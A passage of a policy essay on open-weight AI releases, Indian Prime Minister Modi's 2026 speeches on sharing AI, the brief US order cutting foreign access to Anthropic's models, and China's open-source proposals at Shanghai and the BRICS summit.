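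Defenders would get the model too, and an open release might make the world safer if they could repair flaws faster than attackers exploited them. The Glasswing ledger gives reason to doubt that they could, since thousands of reports are waiting for a fix even though the model that found them is still closed. Of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited, but it is unclear whether exploitation would stay this rare if anyone could run such a model without supervision.

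The answer also varies by country. Tse and colleagues say the same release may be acceptable in a society that can absorb the harm and unacceptable in one that can't. This is awkward for Modi because many of the countries he wants to help have the most to gain from free models but the fewest people to defend hospitals and power grids against attacks that use them.

One weakness of using marginal risk as a guide is that small increases compound. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5% over the one before, each may look acceptable, but together they raise it by 63%. Bengio and colleagues warn about this and add that marginal risk is hard to estimate in practice.

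Developers can choose a middle course between full release and none. Tse and colleagues recommend light checks for models well below the frontier, standard tests for those that match it, and intensive testing with outside audits for any that exceed it. If a model crosses a "red line", such as a serious ability to assist biological attacks, the developer should hold it back. For GLM-5.3, in August 2026, Z.AI gave vetted security partners access first, then opened a service to more users, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Z.AI co-wrote the framework that presents this as a good example, but the procedure is sensible because it gives defenders a head start and lets the developer change its mind at any point before publishing the weights.

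### Modi's nuclear comparison

In the February 2026 address, according to the text on PMIndia, Modi compared AI with nuclear power, which he said had shown both "destructive force" and "positive contributions". He concluded that AI does harm if it lacks direction and good if people guide it well.

The comparison fits badly with his call for sharing later in the same speech. Governments let anyone read a physics textbook but restrict access to enriched uranium. A similar policy for AI would be to publish research and most models but restrict the few that could do the most harm. Modi didn't mention how governments control nuclear materials, and he made no exception for dangerous models.

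Weights are harder to control than uranium in one important respect, since anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing, and this makes the decision to release them more serious. But India has reasons to dislike the nuclear precedent. It has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states. A similar treaty for AI could leave the strongest models with a few countries and make everyone else ask for access, which is close to what Modi complains about.

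In February Modi asked for watermarks and authenticity labels on AI-generated content, but Tse and colleagues say that people running an open-weight model can remove or bypass them. He also said that AI should have "the open sky" but that people must keep command of it. His example was satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver. He didn't say who would be in charge of a model after its release.

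In a second speech at the summit, Modi wanted AI platforms to be a "glass box" whose safety rules people can see and verify, according to PMIndia's official summary, *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He also cited the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine with a single goal uses up the world's resources to achieve it. The glass box idea doesn't restrict open models, but it doesn't require them either, because a company could publish its safety rules and keep its weights private.

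In Johannesburg, Modi called for open-source technology and then for strict bans on misuse as part of a global compact. In Paris, he asked for open-source systems and, separately, for action on cybersecurity. He did not explain in these speeches how open release fits with preventing misuse, or name a level of capability above which developers should keep a model closed.

His electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has been more careful. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, he called for "responsible openness of AI models" and described "dangerous capability thresholds" as a practical approach, but he didn't say where India would set them.

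## American restrictions and China's open-source offer in 2026

Before June 2026, few governments had planned for the United States cutting off their access to an AI model they were already using. That month, it cut off access for all foreigners at once. Modi responded within days, asking for something quite different from what he had urged in February.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which was mostly for vetted organisations. Three days later the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

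The government cited national security. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get past its safeguards with carefully written requests. The company said its own tests had found only minor, known weaknesses, and that these didn't justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Until then, American export controls had mostly covered chips and other hardware. A country cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has, but it can't keep using a closed model once it loses access.

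The restrictions applied to American allies too. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in Evian, France, the following week, and Britain asked for an exemption. The Americans refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Macron said France wouldn't buy models from these companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch".

Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed.

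Foreign customers of any American frontier developer had reason to worry, because the restrictions extended beyond Anthropic. The order might have reflected Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon earlier that year over military uses of its models, but OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June, at the government's request.

The order would not have affected an open-weight model already running abroad. A hospital in Pune using Sarvam's model on its own machines, for example, would have seen no disruption on 12 June, though it would have been using a much weaker model.

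### The argument in India

Sridhar Vembu, who founded the Indian software company Zoho, responded that "technology is the ultimate weapon". He urged Indian organisations to try smaller models, including domestic and open-source ones, according to Outlook Business. Others wanted India to build its own frontier models, which would be hard to fund. Sarvam was reportedly trying to raise about $300 million at the time, while bankers expected Anthropic's stock-market listing to raise at least a hundred times as much.

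Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the technology company Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of its rival TCS, have argued that India would gain more from practical applications than from racing to build the largest models. This makes sense on cost, but an application built on a closed American model stops working if that model becomes unavailable. Vembu's advice would help here, because a firm that can switch its application to an open-weight model could keep it running, even if the replacement is worse.

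For some work, though, a smaller model isn't much of a replacement. A bank that wants to find flaws in its software before attackers do needs a model at least as good as the attackers' model. Modi raised this use at the G7.

### Modi's request to the G7

Modi spoke in Evian on 17 June, five days after the order. According to the text on PMIndia, he said that frontier models were creating "unprecedented opportunities" in cybersecurity, and that no country could be truly secure in cyberspace unless all countries were. He said access to these technologies "should therefore be broad and inclusive", and that democratic nations "should have access to such AI models" to protect their critical information infrastructure, the computer systems on which essential services depend.

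Modi didn't name Anthropic, the United States or the order. DW reported that he had called for access to "US AI models", which is probably what he meant, given the timing.

The speech doesn't mention open source, and "access" doesn't require anyone to publish anything. In February Modi had wanted code that anyone could improve, but in June he wanted permission to use models that would stay closed. If Anthropic gave a bank in Mumbai access to Mythos 5, Washington could order the company to cut it off again.

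Modi asked for access to the models only for democracies, but his reasoning also supports a broader request. If no country is secure until all are, the power grid of a one-party state such as Vietnam needs protecting too, and attackers can use a badly defended network there to reach targets elsewhere. For the Global South as a whole, he asked that the "benefits of AI" reach every country, which is closer to the cautious wording of the New Delhi Declaration than to his own speech at that summit. He didn't say who would decide which countries counted as democracies. The test suited India, since it would admit India and exclude China.

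Modi also proposed common standards for AI, and cited civil aviation and shipping as industries with successful global rules. Aircraft makers follow common safety rules without publishing their designs, so common AI standards are also compatible with closed models.

### A changed request or the same principle

Modi's G7 speech can be read as a retreat. In February he had criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a strategic asset and develop it confidentially. Four months later he asked for access to models developed that way, and he no longer asked the developers to share them with everyone.

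A more generous interpretation is that he wants wide access and applied this principle to a case where open release would be reckless. Giving defenders in many countries supervised access to a model that finds security flaws would spread much of the benefit with less of the danger. This would also supply the exception for dangerous models that his February address lacked.

The generous interpretation makes for better policy, but little in the speech supports it. Modi didn't say these models were too dangerous to publish, and a principle of wide access doesn't explain why only democracies should have them. A simpler explanation is that Indian users had just lost the models and he wanted them back. He still wanted wider access, but the method he proposed in Evian would leave India dependent on American permission. He doesn't seem to have obtained even a firm promise of that permission. The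 conditions Sobhan reports are commitments by Anthropic to the US government, with no guarantee for foreign users.

The next day Modi spoke at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. "Technology can lead to progress, only when it is democratized," he said, according to PMIndia (2026). In February he had said nearly the same thing about AI, but used the word "shared" instead of "democratized". Democratising a technology is a weaker requirement than sharing it, since a company can democratise a technology by selling it cheaply to many people.

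His examples fit that weaker meaning. He praised India's payment system, a digital document wallet with 700 million users, and an AI application that advises women dairy farmers in their own language. He called the payment system and the wallet "digital public goods", but he admired them for how many people they reached. He said AI means "All Inclusive" for India, and he didn't mention open source in this speech either.

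### Xi's speech in Shanghai

A month later, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Chinese President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He said AI must always stay under human control. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Many people took this as a reference to American export controls, though he didn't name the United States.

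Xi was no more precise than Modi about what "open source" requires, but Chinese companies had much larger models to offer. During the conference, the Beijing company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and described it as the largest open-source model in the world, according to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026). It has about 27 times as many parameters as Sarvam's larger model, which makes it much more expensive to run, though not necessarily 27 times as capable. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 5,600 gigabytes and would fill 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing them to half a byte per parameter would reduce that to 18 chips but lose some precision.

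Xi didn't offer the computing power for this. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, an average of 1,000 a year, which isn't many for the whole developing world. He also promised centres for applying AI, in partnership with regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

He also celebrated the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Governments had signed an agreement to set it up on 16 July, with 29 founding members. They include Brazil, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). The Brazilian government said members could use the organization to coordinate strategy and do scientific work together, including on open-source systems.

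India isn't one of the founders, as AIthropology Lab points out in its Hindi research note *खुला होना साझा होना नहीं है* ("Being open is not being shared", 2026). The note doesn't give a reason, and the Indian government doesn't seem to have given one publicly.

India may have stayed out of the Shanghai organisation partly because it would gain little prestige from joining a Chinese body, particularly one that Pakistan had helped to found. India had just hosted its own summit and wants to lead the Global South on AI. It also belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, and an analyst quoted by Ng and Chan described the Shanghai organisation as China's answer to that partnership. Few governments seem willing to join both camps. The United States signed a separate statement on AI with 35 countries in June, and only Kazakhstan is reported to have both signed it and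 joined the Shanghai organisation.

### Xi's proposals at the BRICS summit

India chaired BRICS in 2026, so Modi was the host when Xi made his offer to the group in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September.

Xi (2026) again encouraged open source and sharing in his speech on the first day, published in Chinese as *习近平在金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤第一阶段会议的讲话（全文）*. He invited the BRICS countries to take part in the Shanghai organisation and proposed that they work together on AI in manufacturing. He also attacked "small yard, high fences", an American slogan for strict controls on a few important technologies, saying that such fences only divide the world and confine the people who build them.

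Xi made the more specific proposal on the second day. In *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*, Xi (2026) said China "will be a pioneer in establishing a BRICS AI open source community". China would also support cooperation on developing and using large language models, and hold seminars and training courses.

The official Chinese version, *习近平在金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤第二阶段会议的讲话（全文）* (Xi, 2026), uses *zhuanqu* where the English has "community". The word means a special zone or section, such as a dedicated section of a website. A community suggests members who contribute work and have some say in how it runs, but a zone could be no more than a place where BRICS members download Chinese models. Xi didn't say in either version who would run it, what licences would apply, or whether anyone would supply computing power. The Hindustan Times headline, *China will lead creation of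 open source AI for Brics* (2026), therefore overstates what he offered, which was a place for sharing AI and help with using it. He didn't commit China to releasing any particular model.

### What the BRICS leaders adopted

The leaders adopted their joint declaration on 12 September (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). They agreed to cooperate on improving access to AI resources, promoting trustworthy AI, supporting research and reducing risks (webindia123, 2026, *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation*). The declaration praised India's February summit and acknowledged the Shanghai conference.

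AIthropology Lab observes that the declaration doesn't adopt Xi's open-source zone as a joint project. The zone is therefore a Chinese plan rather than a BRICS policy. Its absence from the declaration isn't evidence that India blocked the idea, since the leaders had approved the text a day before Xi announced it. India had not responded as of the 13th, according to Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026). Xi will have another chance to win the group's support when China chairs BRICS in 2027.

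The declaration supports open source indirectly. In it, the leaders committed to carrying out their 2025 statement on governing AI, which had encouraged open-source development and open foundational models. They also called for protecting intellectual property used in AI training and paying its owners fairly. That could make it harder for developers to publish their training data, though it wouldn't stop them from publishing weights.

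### Modi on "weaponisation"

Modi made his best-known remark at the summit in his closing speech, given in Hindi on 13 September: "The weaponisation of technology and critical minerals can hinder our shared progress" (translated in Hindustan Times' *PM Modi flags ‘weaponisation’ of technology, minerals at Brics outreach session*, 2026). He said this was why "we" had emphasised inclusivity in the adoption of technology.

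Modi was probably warning both the United States and China. He named no country, but after the events of June, the remark about technology sounds like a complaint about Washington, while the remark about minerals applies better to Beijing. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and its export controls in 2025 disrupted supplies to Indian carmakers. Modi made the remark while sitting beside Xi, according to IANS's *BRICS Summit* (2026). A headline that presents him as siding with China against America would be wrong.

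In IANS's account, Modi neither accepted nor rejected Xi's offer and didn't call for open source himself. He proposed a network of start-up incubators, a start-up fund, and a digital farming network that would use AI and digital public infrastructure to meet farmers' needs. He also urged the group to move its agreements from "files to real-life impact", according to Fortune's *Indian PM Narendra Modi calls out BRICS nations* (2026).

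On 6 October Modi met board members of the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators. He told them that democratising technology was essential if nobody was to be left behind, and that digital services should be affordable, particularly in the Global South. Rediff's *Modi Calls For Democratisation Of Technology For Global South* (2026) also reports that he wanted global standards for new technologies and ways to trace AI-generated content to its origin. An operator could meet all of these familiar requests with closed models. The United States, whose government issued the June order, is due to host the next G20 summit in mid-December and will chair the discussion if Modi raises the subject again there.

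### Chinese models on Indian machines

India can want China's open models and still object to Chinese leadership. It already distrusts Chinese digital services, and in 2020 it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps after a border clash in which 20 Indian soldiers died.

India has treated DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that publishes its models' weights and also runs a chat service, more selectively. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools such as DeepSeek and the American service ChatGPT on office devices, because they could expose confidential government data, Reuters reported. The instruction was not a national ban. In the same week Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

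The two decisions are consistent, because a user's data goes to whoever operates the machines, and that needn't be the developer.

| | Closed American model | DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek's weights on Indian servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where users' data goes | To the developer or its cloud provider | To China | To the Indian operator |
| Who can cut off access | The company or Washington | The company or Beijing | Only the operator or the Indian government |
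| Who decides when the model changes | The company | The company | The operator |
| What India must supply | Payment | Very little | Chips, electricity and engineers |

Running the weights in India doesn't remove every Chinese influence. A model can repeat Beijing's positions on subjects such as the disputed border because its developer trained it to. Indian engineers can test for such problems and train the model further, but they can't be sure of finding them all. India would also depend on Chinese companies for new versions, and those companies could stop publishing them.

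Still, India can get this benefit without joining the Shanghai organisation or taking part in Xi's zone, because an Indian ministry can download a Chinese company's weights once they are published. Membership might bring training, or some influence over what the companies publish next, but India would have to weigh this against strengthening an institution that its main rival leads.

### American objections to Chinese models

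American politicians and several AI companies, including Anthropic, have accused Chinese developers of illicit "distillation", which means training their models on the answers of American models to copy those models' abilities. Ng and Chan report that Beijing calls the accusation "groundless". American policymakers also worry that Chinese AI is an economic threat.

None of this stops India from running Chinese weights, but it could make them awkward for Indian firms with American customers. An open-weight model from an American company would avoid the dispute. It would also give India more than Modi asked for in Evian, because Washington couldn't switch it off after Indian users had downloaded it.
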